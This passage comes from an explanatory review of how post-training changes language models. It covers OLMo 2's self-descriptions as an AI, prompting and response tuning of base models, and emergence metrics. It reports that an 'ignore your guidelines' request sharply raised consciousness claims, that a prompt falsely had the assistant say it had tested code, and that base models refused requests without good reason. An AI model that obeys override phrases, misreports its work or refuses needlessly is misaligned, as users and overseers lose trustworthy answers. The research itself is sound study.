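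The main contrast would probably hold under a proper count. Even if the phrase were a hundred times as common in the real corpus as in Dolma, it would still be more than ninety times as common in the instruction mixture as in that corpus. The estimate of 1,100 examples is much less certain, because it would rise to about 110,000 under the same assumption.

The count for the instruction mixture may be slightly off as well. For the one-billion-parameter model, Walsh and colleagues removed synthetic examples that mentioned a date cutoff, because they had noticed that these were associated with replies that open with "As an AI language model". If Šekrst counted the unfiltered mixture, the true figure is somewhat lower. The filtering is also evidence against her remark that every sentence in an instruction mixture reflects a decision. The mixture's 866,138 prompts come from existing datasets and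 synthetic text, and the developers, who considered this opening undesirable, seem to have inherited it and only partly removed it.

The eight mid-training checkpoints behaved like the model at the end of pretraining, even though the mid-training data included some instruction examples. Later base models are a less clean test because *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix that includes part of the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data, the basis for OLMo 2's instruction mixture.

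### What each post-training stage changed

In her main runs, Šekrst gave the post-trained models their chat template and the base model raw text. She then ran the post-trained models again on raw text, so that all the models received the same format.

| Measure | Format | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-ascriptions, all framings | Template | – | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
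| | Raw text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Assertions, bare question | Template | – | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| | Raw text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Denials, negated framing | Template | – | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| | Raw text | 53.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

With the template, nearly all of the rise in AI self-ascription came at supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation hardly changed how often the speaker was an AI, but it halved the assertions of consciousness under the bare question. Šekrst describes this stage as an annotator choosing between answers. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the annotator, having it rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

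One next-word item, "As an AI language model, I don't have", shows the effect of fine-tuning without any template. The six candidates are "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data". At the end of pretraining, the base model gave "access" 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.1%. Pythia gave much the same answer, though the opening phrase can't have appeared in the Pile, so the preference for "access" seems to come from ordinary English about what people don't have. After fine-tuning, "feelings" and "access" each had about 25%, and "opinions" had 30%. Fine-tuning therefore changed what the model predicts an AI speaker will say. Because the prompt already identifies the speaker as an AI, this item doesn't test whether the model would do so unprompted.

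The post-trained models received the chat requests inside their template, and the Instruct model's answers about itself varied with the wording. Asked "Are you conscious?", it denied being conscious in 23 of 25 samples. When the request ruled out hedging and called for one word, denials fell to 15 and assertions rose to 9. When the request told the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it asserted consciousness 19 times. The model from the fine-tuning stage had done so only 3 times in response to the same request. Preference optimisation and the last round of reinforcement learning together therefore made the model less likely to assert consciousness when asked the bare question, but much more likely to do so when told to ignore its guidelines.

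When asked to write a diary entry "as yourself", the Instruct model described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, with walks by a river, birdsong and a jog through the park. When asked for the diary of a fictional AI, it described an AI's life in 12 of 25. It followed the request in both cases and was able to write as an AI, but the word "yourself" did not lead it to do so. In the same template, it did answer "Are you conscious?" as an AI. Even after post-training, whether the speaker is an AI depends on the kind of text the user asks for.

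Šekrst allows that an assistant's "I" may always refer to the deployed system, so she concludes only that the Instruct model's descriptions can't all be reports about one thing. She applies this equally to denials and assertions. She is also careful not to read too much into the shift towards first-person answers, since a novelist who switches from "he" to "I" changes the narrative position without becoming the character.

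### Without the chat template

On raw text, most of the trained self-description disappeared. AI self-ascriptions in the Instruct model fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, and $\rho$ fell from 1.95 to 0.17. In the negated framing, denials returned to about the base model's level. The weights and questions were the same, so the format made the difference. Šekrst had not set out to test this, but she reports that no rewording of a question had as large an effect.

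Without the assistant marker, "Are you conscious?" is again a line in an unknown document, and whoever answers it is most likely human. Still, the self-ascription rate stayed at about three times the base model's 1.8%, so fine-tuning had also made AI speakers somewhat more likely in plain text.

Šekrst warns that raw text is unusual input for a chat-trained model, so its behaviour there may not reveal what training changed apart from the model's response to the chat format. She also did not test the base model with the chat template, reasoning that base models don't adhere to one. But a base model might react to a format that names an assistant, and without that test we can't tell how much of the difference comes from training the model on the markers and how much from the words in them.

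### Sentence triplets

Šekrst's triplets avoid the format problem because every model scores the same plain sentences. Each triplet contains a mental and a mechanical sentence about "I", like the pair about anxiety and GPUs, and a mental sentence about someone else, such as "You feel anxious today".

In the base model, the average log probability per token was 1.11 higher for the mental "I" sentences than for the mechanical ones, so each token was about three times as probable on average. In the Instruct model the gap was 0.87. Even after post-training, then, the model assigns a higher probability to plain text in which "I" has feelings than to plain text in which "I" runs on hardware, which fits the diary entries.

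The base model favoured the mental sentences about "I" over those about other subjects by 0.15. Fine-tuning reversed this to a preference of 0.36 for the sentences about others, which fell to 0.22 in the Instruct model. This is weak evidence that the model learned that it has no feelings while its user does, because only two of the ten triplets have "you" as the other subject. The other subjects include "she", "dogs", "the rock" and "octopuses".

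Another possible explanation is that instruction data contain fewer "I feel" sentences relative to sentences about others, and the average frequencies do shift in that direction. But across the seven triplets Šekrst could check, the shift in frequency correlated negatively with the shift in the model (−0.38), the opposite of what this explanation predicts, though seven cases are too few to rule it out. She first took the reversal as evidence against a self-model, but now draws no conclusion from it.

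### Model size

Every model in the study has between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Šekrst says her results don't settle anything about much larger assistants with different training, and that each family of models would need its own study.

A related experiment suggests that model size may matter more after post-training than before it. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire to 206 open models, 82 of them base models. Part of it measures how readily a model claims distress, loss of control and similar states when told to answer as itself. Parameter count barely correlated with this score among base models (0.11), but larger post-trained models claimed such states less (−0.42). If AI self-ascription follows the same pattern, Šekrst's base-model results are more likely to hold at larger sizes than her results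 for the Instruct model.

The Instruct model may change its answers partly because it is small, but there is evidence against generalising in either direction. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) tested models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters with many versions of the question and found that they tended not to claim consciousness. The smallest of these are about the size of Šekrst's, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Rewording a question is also a milder test than telling a model to ignore its guidelines.

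Plisiecki and colleagues also found that base models agreed with the distress items slightly more when asked to answer as a typical person than when asked to answer as themselves, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a base model took "yourself" to mean just any person, there should be no gap. So the word has some effect before post-training, though the model could be answering as a particular kind of human, a fictional machine or anyone else. The researchers restricted the base models' answers to numbers on the response scale, so we can't tell who was speaking. We would need open questions like Šekrst's to find out whether larger base models ever answer as themselves.

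## How small a change makes a base model follow instructions

When Pythia answered "Are you conscious?" as an interviewee, it wrote the addressee's reply. Requests are harder for a base model because an answer is only one of many plausible continuations of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". Between 2021 and 2024, several groups looked for small changes that make an answer the most likely continuation. Their experiments measure only whether a model writes the requested text.

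### Transcripts as prompts

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways base models fail at requests: they repeat the question, make up more questions, add background to the question, or answer it badly. The first three are reasonable ways to continue some documents, so a prompt that makes those documents unlikely should help, without any change to the weights.

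Thomas's introduction to a transcript does this by describing the document. In a second test, Thomas replaced the user question that Qwen3-0.6B-Base had made up with a request for an antonym of "complicated". The model gave "simple", in a clumsy sentence, and then made up another question about reality and fiction. Thomas had once taken OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as evidence that a base model could do this, and only later realised that it had already been trained to follow instructions.

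Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave models a transcript of fourteen conversations in which a human asks for help and a polite, accurate assistant gives it. Two of the researchers, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the conversations, which total about 4,600 words. The new request goes at the end, after the label "Human:", and the model continues after "Assistant:". Every earlier request in the transcript has a helpful answer, so another helpful answer is the likely continuation.

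The model ends its answer by writing "Human:", the label for the next speaker, and the software stops it there so that it doesn't write the human's next message too. Askell and colleagues had to block this label when they measured how toxic the models' text was, because the models tended to add lines in which the human thanked the assistant. These lines lowered the average toxicity more than the prompt did.

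People compared the answers of five prompted models in about 6,000 head-to-head tests. The smallest model, with about 200 million parameters, won 16% of its comparisons with the largest, which had 52 billion. For the largest model, a prompt with one conversation worked nearly as well as the full prompt with fourteen, winning 47% of the comparisons between the two. These tests don't show how much a prompt helps, because the researchers left out models with no prompt, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place.

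They also found a way to move the effect of the prompt into the weights, which they call context distillation. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The new model learns to predict without the prompt what the original predicts with it. This is different from fine-tuning on the text of the prompt. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list only gets better at counting and doesn't start a new text with 64. People chose the distilled models' answers over the prompted models' answers 46% of the time.

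A prompted model's answer can be useful even if its first-person claims are false. For a coding test, Askell and colleagues began the assistant's turn with "I've tested this function myself", though the model had tested nothing. Presumably they wanted to make working code the likely continuation. They also worried that a prompted model might imitate its training data and imply that it could book a flight. Both claims describe a capable assistant in a transcript better than they describe the model.

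### Three example answers

Lin and colleagues got good answers from a much shorter prompt, which they call URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt contains a description of an AI assistant and three example queries with answers. The answers start by engaging with the question, often list numbered points, and end with a friendly summary. In one, the assistant declines to help torture a friend who stole money and suggests better ways to deal with the friend.

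The researchers compared this with simpler prompts. One contained only headings for the query and the answer, and another used plainly written examples. A third followed *In-Context Alignment* (2023), which searched a store of 9,716 prompts for those most like the new request and showed the model their answers. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
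|---|---|---|---|
| Base, headings only | 3.05 | – | 3.70 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | – | – |
| Base, examples similar to the request | 3.98 | – | – |
| Base, URIAL prompt | 4.22 | 4.57 | 4.72 |
| Developer's tuned version | 4.10 | 4.36 | 4.50 |

With the URIAL prompt, all three base models scored higher for helpfulness than the versions their developers had tuned. The choice of examples made little difference for Mistral-7B, and Llama-2-70B reached 4.60 with only one example.

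Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning had changed by taking answers from Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat version and checking how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly near the start of the answer and in words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

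They read this as support for a hypothesis from LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only about 1,000 selected pairs of requests and responses. The model's answers compared well with ChatGPT's. The hypothesis is that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with people. In terms of the earlier sum over kinds of document, tuning would raise $p(d \mid x)$ for documents in which a helpful answer comes next, and leave $p(y \mid x, d)$ mostly unchanged.

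The 77.7% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because at every position the base model sees the chat model's answer so far, which already shows that the document contains an answer. Generating text on its own, the base model could produce a different first token and end up writing a list of requests. Hewitt and colleagues add that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to know which moves to change and how.

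### Which parts of the prompt matter

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested the URIAL prompt on more models and on MT-Bench, a standard test in which each request has a follow-up and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The base models outscored their official tuned versions on first requests in only two of nine comparisons, both with models from Lin and colleagues' study. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first requests and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the tuned GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

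The follow-up scores may be low because the model is continuing the kind of document in its prompt, where every example has one question and one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a second turn to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

They also changed the examples to find out what the model takes from them.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
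|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Three questions, each with another one's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Three questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Examples with only questions made the models worse, as one would expect if they make a model more likely to produce a list of questions. Answers alone worked almost as well as complete pairs, so the examples don't have to show how an answer relates to a question. But if they show a wrong relation, the model picks it up and its own answers get worse.

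The scores without any examples are surprisingly good. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the decoding settings, which took the most likely token at each step and penalised repetition. So base models seem unable to follow instructions partly because of how researchers generate text from them.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reproduces the prompt, which introduces conversations between a human and "an AI assistant (you)". Removing this line and the rules after it made no clear difference to the score of the base model, Mistral-7B, so the model didn't need to be called "you" to answer.

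### Training on answers without requests

Examples in a prompt work without their questions, and Hewitt and colleagues found that the same is largely true of training. Ordinary instruction tuning averages the loss given earlier over $k$ pairs. What they call response tuning uses the same responses $y_i$ but replaces each request $x_i$ with an empty message, written $\varnothing$:

$$L_{\text{instruction}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) \qquad L_{\text{response}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \varnothing)$$

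Training data of this kind might include a tiramisu recipe in the assistant's turn, but never a request for one, so it can teach a model what answers look like but not how to match them to requests.

Hewitt and colleagues used the 1,030 training examples from LIMA and two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They compared each model's answers to new requests with those from a version of the same model that had ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. An automatic judge chose the better answer, correcting for length, so a 50% win rate would mean that the two were equally good.

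| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Response tuning | 43.3% | 43.7% |

A caption in their appendix gives 36% for OLMo-7B, but the main results and the text both have 43.7%.

Some LIMA responses start by restating the question, which could teach a model how answers relate to requests. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to find 99 such responses and rewrite them without the restatement. With the rewritten responses, OLMo-7B's win rate was 43.3%, so restated questions probably don't explain the result, though the win rate varied more between training runs.

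An and colleagues independently ran much the same experiment on four newer base models. Three students rated the answers to 805 requests, and the table shows the share they found unacceptable when the training data came from LIMA.

| Base model | Untuned | Response tuning | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 13% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96% | 5% | 3% |
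| Gemma-2-2B | 99% | 17% | 14% |

An and colleagues also added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models then refused unsafe requests much more often, and refused harmless ones about as often as models trained on pairs did. Each refusal explained the policy behind it, which gave the models some information about what to refuse. But they still had to recognise which new requests the policy covered without having seen any requests in this training.

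### Ranking a right answer above a wrong one

The ranking figures given earlier for Llama-2-7B, 80.4% before instruction tuning and 77.4% after it, suggest that base models can already match answers to requests. They may still not answer, because other text can be more probable than any answer. To get these figures, Hewitt and colleagues took two random pairs from a dataset and checked whether

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

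where response′ belongs to the other instruction. Guessing would give 50%. OLMo-7B passed for 74.5% of pairs before instruction tuning and 74.3% after it.

An example with invented log probabilities shows how this can lead to instruction-following. Suppose the request is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". Suppose also that response tuning adds 18 to the log probability of anything that looks like an assistant's answer, whatever the request, and does not change the log probability of other text.

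| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Beat six egg yolks with the sugar, then fold in the mascarpone." | −24 | −6 |
| "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." | −41 | −23 |
| "Give me a recipe for cake." | −9 | −9 |

Before training, the recipe is about 24 million times as probable as the answer about water, so the model passes the ranking test. But another request is over three million times as probable as the recipe, so that is what the model would usually write. Afterwards the recipe is about twenty times as probable as the other request. It is still ahead of the answer about water by the same factor, since both answers gained 18. (The probabilities would need rescaling to add up to one, which wouldn't change the order.)

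Real response tuning doesn't have to work this neatly. The ranking test is also fairly easy, because a wrong answer taken from a random pair is usually about a different topic. A model could pass by noticing that egg yolks go with tiramisu, even if it couldn't tell a recipe from a history of the dessert. But the formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, so a short wrong answer can beat a long right one, which probably lowers the scores of both base and tuned models. The win rates after response tuning are better evidence of a link between request and answer, because the model has to write the answers itself.

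### Poems, sums and chess games

Response tuning still teaches a model what good answers to a wide range of requests look like. Hewitt and colleagues next fine-tuned the same models on a single task at a time, with the inputs included, so that the training data showed the wrong kind of answer for most requests. They again compared these models with the LIMA-tuned versions.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
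|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for Llama-2-7B trained on poems, but in the results table that is the figure for maths problems.

Except after chess training, the models answered ordinary requests normally, with traces of their training. When asked how the US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists that open its training recipes, and then gave a somewhat coherent answer. The maths model closely followed the style of its training data on requests that resembled maths problems. On most other requests, the main trace was that it ended with four hash signs and a number, which is how the training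 data mark a final result.

The chess model almost always wrote a chess game, whatever the request. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because games start in so few ways that the opening moves are very predictable. The inputs may also matter. A chess input contains only the two players' ratings and no request, so fine-tuning on it is more like training a model to continue a game record than to answer someone. But the recipe inputs are little more than titles, and training on those did work, so the form of the input can't be the whole explanation.

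### An adapter with three rules

Hewitt and colleagues also got Llama-2-7B to follow instructions without any training. They wrote rules that give each possible next token $w$ a score $r(w, x)$ after the text $x$, turned the scores into a probability distribution, and multiplied it by the base model's:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Apart from this rescaling, a score of $r$ multiplies the base model's probability by $e^r$.

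| Rule | Scores | Effect on probability | Win rate without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the end-of-text token more likely as the answer gets longer | 15 × length / 250 | About 400 times higher after 100 tokens | 10.4% |
| Adjust 15 fixed tokens | −5 for "I", −6 for "should", +1 for "!" and others | About 150 times lower for "I" | 16.3% |
| Penalise tokens already used | −1.5 | About 4.5 times lower | 14.3% |

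With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned version, about the same share as the best single-task model. The answers were often mediocre. One explained the rules of kickball well, but the answer on how the US states got their names was mostly about the size of the country and its first settlers.

The rules make "I" much less likely because Hewitt and colleagues had seen the base model use it, along with "We" and "should", to refuse requests for no good reason. An answer about tiramisu is then very unlikely to begin "I make mine the way my grandmother did" or "I'm an AI". The model can therefore reply as the addressee while hardly ever referring to a speaker, which is a good reason to treat instruction-following and self-reference as separate abilities.

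The code in Hewitt and colleagues' appendix starts collecting used tokens at the user's message, so it penalises tokens from the request as well as the response, although they describe the rules as depending only on the response. This discourages the model from repeating the question, a typical failure of base models. The adapter therefore uses the request a little, but not in a way that could reveal the answer. The researchers also chose the rules and their weights by testing them on a separate set of requests, so the adapter contains some human knowledge of how base models go wrong.

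### Where the link between request and answer comes from

Hewitt and colleagues conclude from response tuning and the ranking test that pretrained models already encode a mapping from instructions to responses. An and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and suggest question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange as one possible source. The mapping need not be a special mechanism for obeying requests, since a model that predicts such threads well has to expect an answer about tiramisu after a question about tiramisu.

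The role tags could have supplied the link instead, since "user" and "assistant" suggest what kind of text belongs in each turn. Hewitt and colleagues repeated response tuning on Llama-2-7B with the tags "A" and "B", and the win rate fell only from 43.3% to 41.8%. An and colleagues kept the usual names but left the user's tag out of the training data, so it first appeared in testing. These controls make it unlikely that the models depend on either the meaning of the tags or practice with the full format, though neither group removed both at once.

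A more serious possibility is that the base models had already trained on instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues can't rule this out for Llama-2-7B, so they also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had said publicly that they did not deliberately include such data in its pretraining. It gained about as much from response tuning. An and colleagues also checked their main result on an OLMo model. For their other models, they argue that the pretraining data can't have contained much text in their chat format, because the untuned models answered so badly in it. But a model could have learned to follow instructions from data in another format, and then needed only a little tuning to follow them in this one.

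*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) gives a related warning that the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may include text written by other language models. If so, these models would still learn the link in pretraining, but possibly from chatbot answers rather than from people answering each other. The OLMo results are the best evidence that a model can learn the link without deliberate instruction data, though they don't rule out the effect of accidentally included chatbot text.

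Response tuning also works with texts that were not written as answers. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, and the model appropriately answered a range of requests in a similarly concise style. However, they had first used GPT-4o to clean up the passages and adjust their tone, so the training text may have sounded more like an assistant than news usually does.

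### What training on pairs adds

The 43% win rate, which is close to even, was against a model tuned on only about a thousand examples. Commercial chat models go through much longer post-training, and Zhao and colleagues found a larger gap between prompted base models and official tuned versions. Adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gap, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. With the same high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on first requests, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

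Training on pairs also helps with the details of a request. An and colleagues used a test that splits each request into requirements and counts how many the answer meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning, and Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%. One request asked for five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

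Some of the remaining gap may come from training on particular tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) argues that directly comparing the scores of base and instruction-tuned models is unfair, because instruction-tuned models have trained on far more task data than the few examples in a base model's prompt.

All of these win rates and ratings come from base models released in 2023 and 2024. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) still used three examples in most of its base-model tests, because base models don't reliably follow a bare instruction. In one task, a single example was enough for the base model to list twenty values that match a given distribution. On at least three of five distributions, both the base model and its tuned version came within 0.10 of the target, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means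 no overlap.

Ordinary instruction tuning may still change much more inside a model than these experiments needed to. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites 2024 work by Wu and colleagues, which found that instruction tuning adjusts attention heads, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, to pick up relations relevant to the instruction. It also shifts other internal representations towards tasks that users ask for. These findings are compatible with the success of a three-rule adapter, because they describe what the usual training does to the network rather than the least change needed to make a base model answer.

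## When instruction-following appears: model size, training stage and training data

Response tuning and similar small changes are applied to finished base models, so they don't show when a model learns to link requests to answers. Researchers often say that an ability "emerges" when they compare small models with large ones, early points in a model's pretraining with later ones, or a model before and after a stage of post-training. These comparisons can give different answers. For example, a small model might ignore every request at the end of pretraining but answer most of them after a little fine-tuning, so size would seem to matter a lot for base models and very little for tuned ones.

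### FLAN and model size

The best-known finding on size comes from FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model from Google. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets to turn the examples into requests such as "Please translate this sentence to French". They then fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters on the reworded data.

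"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether its model, FLAN, could follow instructions for types of task it had not been trained on. The paper grouped its datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and left the cluster being tested out of the training data. A model tested on translation, for example, had been trained on no translation datasets. With the best template for each dataset, FLAN did better than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples.

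Wei and colleagues then repeated the training with models of five sizes. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly forty training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

A model with 8 billion parameters may still be able to follow instructions, because the scores measure accuracy on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A small model could have learned to treat a prompt as a request and still have become less accurate. Wei and colleagues also gave the untuned 137-billion-parameter model prompts in the format that GPT-3's developers had used, because they considered the model unsuited to natural instructions. Even the full-size FLAN beat its base model on only three of the seven tasks that amount to finishing a sentence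 or paragraph. A base model already does such tasks by continuing the text, so an instruction adds little.

Wei and colleagues also trained one version of FLAN on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court.", and another with the dataset's name in place of an instruction. Both did much worse on held-out tasks than the version trained with instructions. This seems to contradict the success of response tuning, but the responses in response tuning show a model what a helpful answer to an open request looks like, which a three-word translation doesn't. FLAN's tests also required the model to work out from the instruction which of several short outputs was wanted.

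### Smaller models after FLAN

A few months after FLAN, labelers preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from the far larger untuned GPT-3, but FLAN and InstructGPT measured different things. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), FLAN showed that tuning a model on some tasks can help it with kinds of questions it hasn't trained on. InstructGPT came with a shift towards open-ended use, and researchers increasingly judged model-generated text. A small model may give pleasing answers to everyday requests without being good at unfamiliar academic tasks.

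Results from later small models confirm that FLAN's threshold was not general. An and colleagues' response tuning worked on a model with only 2 billion parameters. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of models from 600 million to a trillion parameters. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, the smaller models gained most from tuning. Llama3-3B rose from 29% to 67%, while the largest base models often did about as well as their tuned versions.

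Wei and colleagues found the opposite, but they tested FLAN on tasks missing from its training data, whereas mathematics is a standard part of modern post-training. Munjal and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of twenty attempts was right. So small models can gain a lot from tuning, but the Math-500 results don't show whether they would follow instructions for new kinds of task.

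### Checkpoints and stages in OLMo 2

The best way to find out when instruction-following appears during pretraining would be to give bare requests to many checkpoints of one model. IFEval is a suitable test, with 541 prompts whose requirements software can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. But researchers mostly use it on tuned models, and few have published results for a series of pretraining checkpoints.

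*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test of practical instructions based on 7,000 procedures from web pages, on topics from cooking to law. The model gets a goal, such as making glazed nuts in a slow cooker, along with a list of resources and a required number of steps, and has to write the steps. A judge model checks them for any critical failure, such as a missing cooking time, that would prevent someone from reaching the goal. The judge agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time.

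The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 1.6% at the end of pretraining, 6.4% after mid-training and 6.0% after post-training. The final drop is about thirty procedures out of 7,000, which could easily be chance. The rise during mid-training is clearer, but its cause is uncertain because the mid-training data included some instruction examples and was also more selectively chosen in other ways.

In Šekrst's tests, by contrast, the same model did not start describing itself as an AI much more often until supervised fine-tuning. The two studies used very different prompts, but their results suggest that a model can get better at writing the requested text well before it starts to answer as an AI.

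Chang and colleagues took their procedures from the web collection that supplied most of OLMo 2's pretraining text, so the model may have read some of the original pages. This probably didn't affect the scores much, because when the researchers put test material into the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model, its score rose by only 3 points.

For some requests, post-training makes a model worse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* includes a test in which the model must choose between options with stated probabilities, for example A 70% of the time and B 30%. The error, measured over 200 answers, again runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For OLMo 2, the average error rose at every stage:

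| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

A base model's answers vary because it samples from many possible continuations, which helps here. A tuned model tends to settle on one answer.

The researchers also changed the weights in small steps instead of comparing finished stages. They used

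$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

where $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model and $\alpha = 1$ the tuned one. Between OLMo 2's base and fine-tuned versions, the error grew as $\alpha$ increased, and it reached 0.410 at $\alpha = 1.25$, beyond the released model. At least for this behaviour, the tuned model's habit was a matter of degree and didn't switch on at one point.

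### How pass-or-fail scores exaggerate sudden change

A gradual improvement can look sudden if the score counts only complete successes. Suppose an answer to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" needs 100 tokens, and at each token the model has a probability $p$ of staying on task instead of drifting into another request or a forum thread. If the tokens are independent, the probability of a complete answer is $p^{100}$.

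| Probability of staying on task at each token | Probability of a complete 100-token answer |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.97 | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 90% |

A small rise in the probability of each correct token, from 0.95 to 0.99, makes a complete answer of 100 tokens about sixty times as likely. Someone who tested only whole answers would think the model had suddenly learned to follow instructions.

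The how-to scores have a similar threshold, because one critical failure makes the whole procedure fail. If every procedure had eight steps and the steps failed independently, OLMo 2's rise from 1.6% to 6.4% would require each step's success rate to rise only from about 60% to 71%. The same effect is milder in IFEval. A model that meets each requirement 70% of the time will meet all the requirements in a three-requirement prompt only 34% of the time, so scores per prompt are lower than scores per requirement.

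In practice, the tokens of an answer aren't independent. Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ mostly near the beginning of an answer, so a base model that has started on the recipe will probably continue it. The decoding method then creates a different threshold. Suppose that during training the probability of starting a recipe rises steadily from 10% to 60%, while the probability of starting a list of requests falls from 50% to 20%. A researcher who samples many answers will see recipes become steadily more common. With greedy decoding, the model will always write the list until the recipe becomes the more likely opening, then always write the recipe.

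A smoother score doesn't always remove the jump, however. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that emergence results from the choice of metric, and they recommend replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) still saw a sharp improvement with the Brier score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They argue that such jumps also depend on how much the training data resemble the test.

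### How training data can look like emergence

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They described a model's accuracy $A$ as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores stay at $r$ until $\log C$ passes $c_e$, the point of emergence, and then rise with slope $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same $C$.

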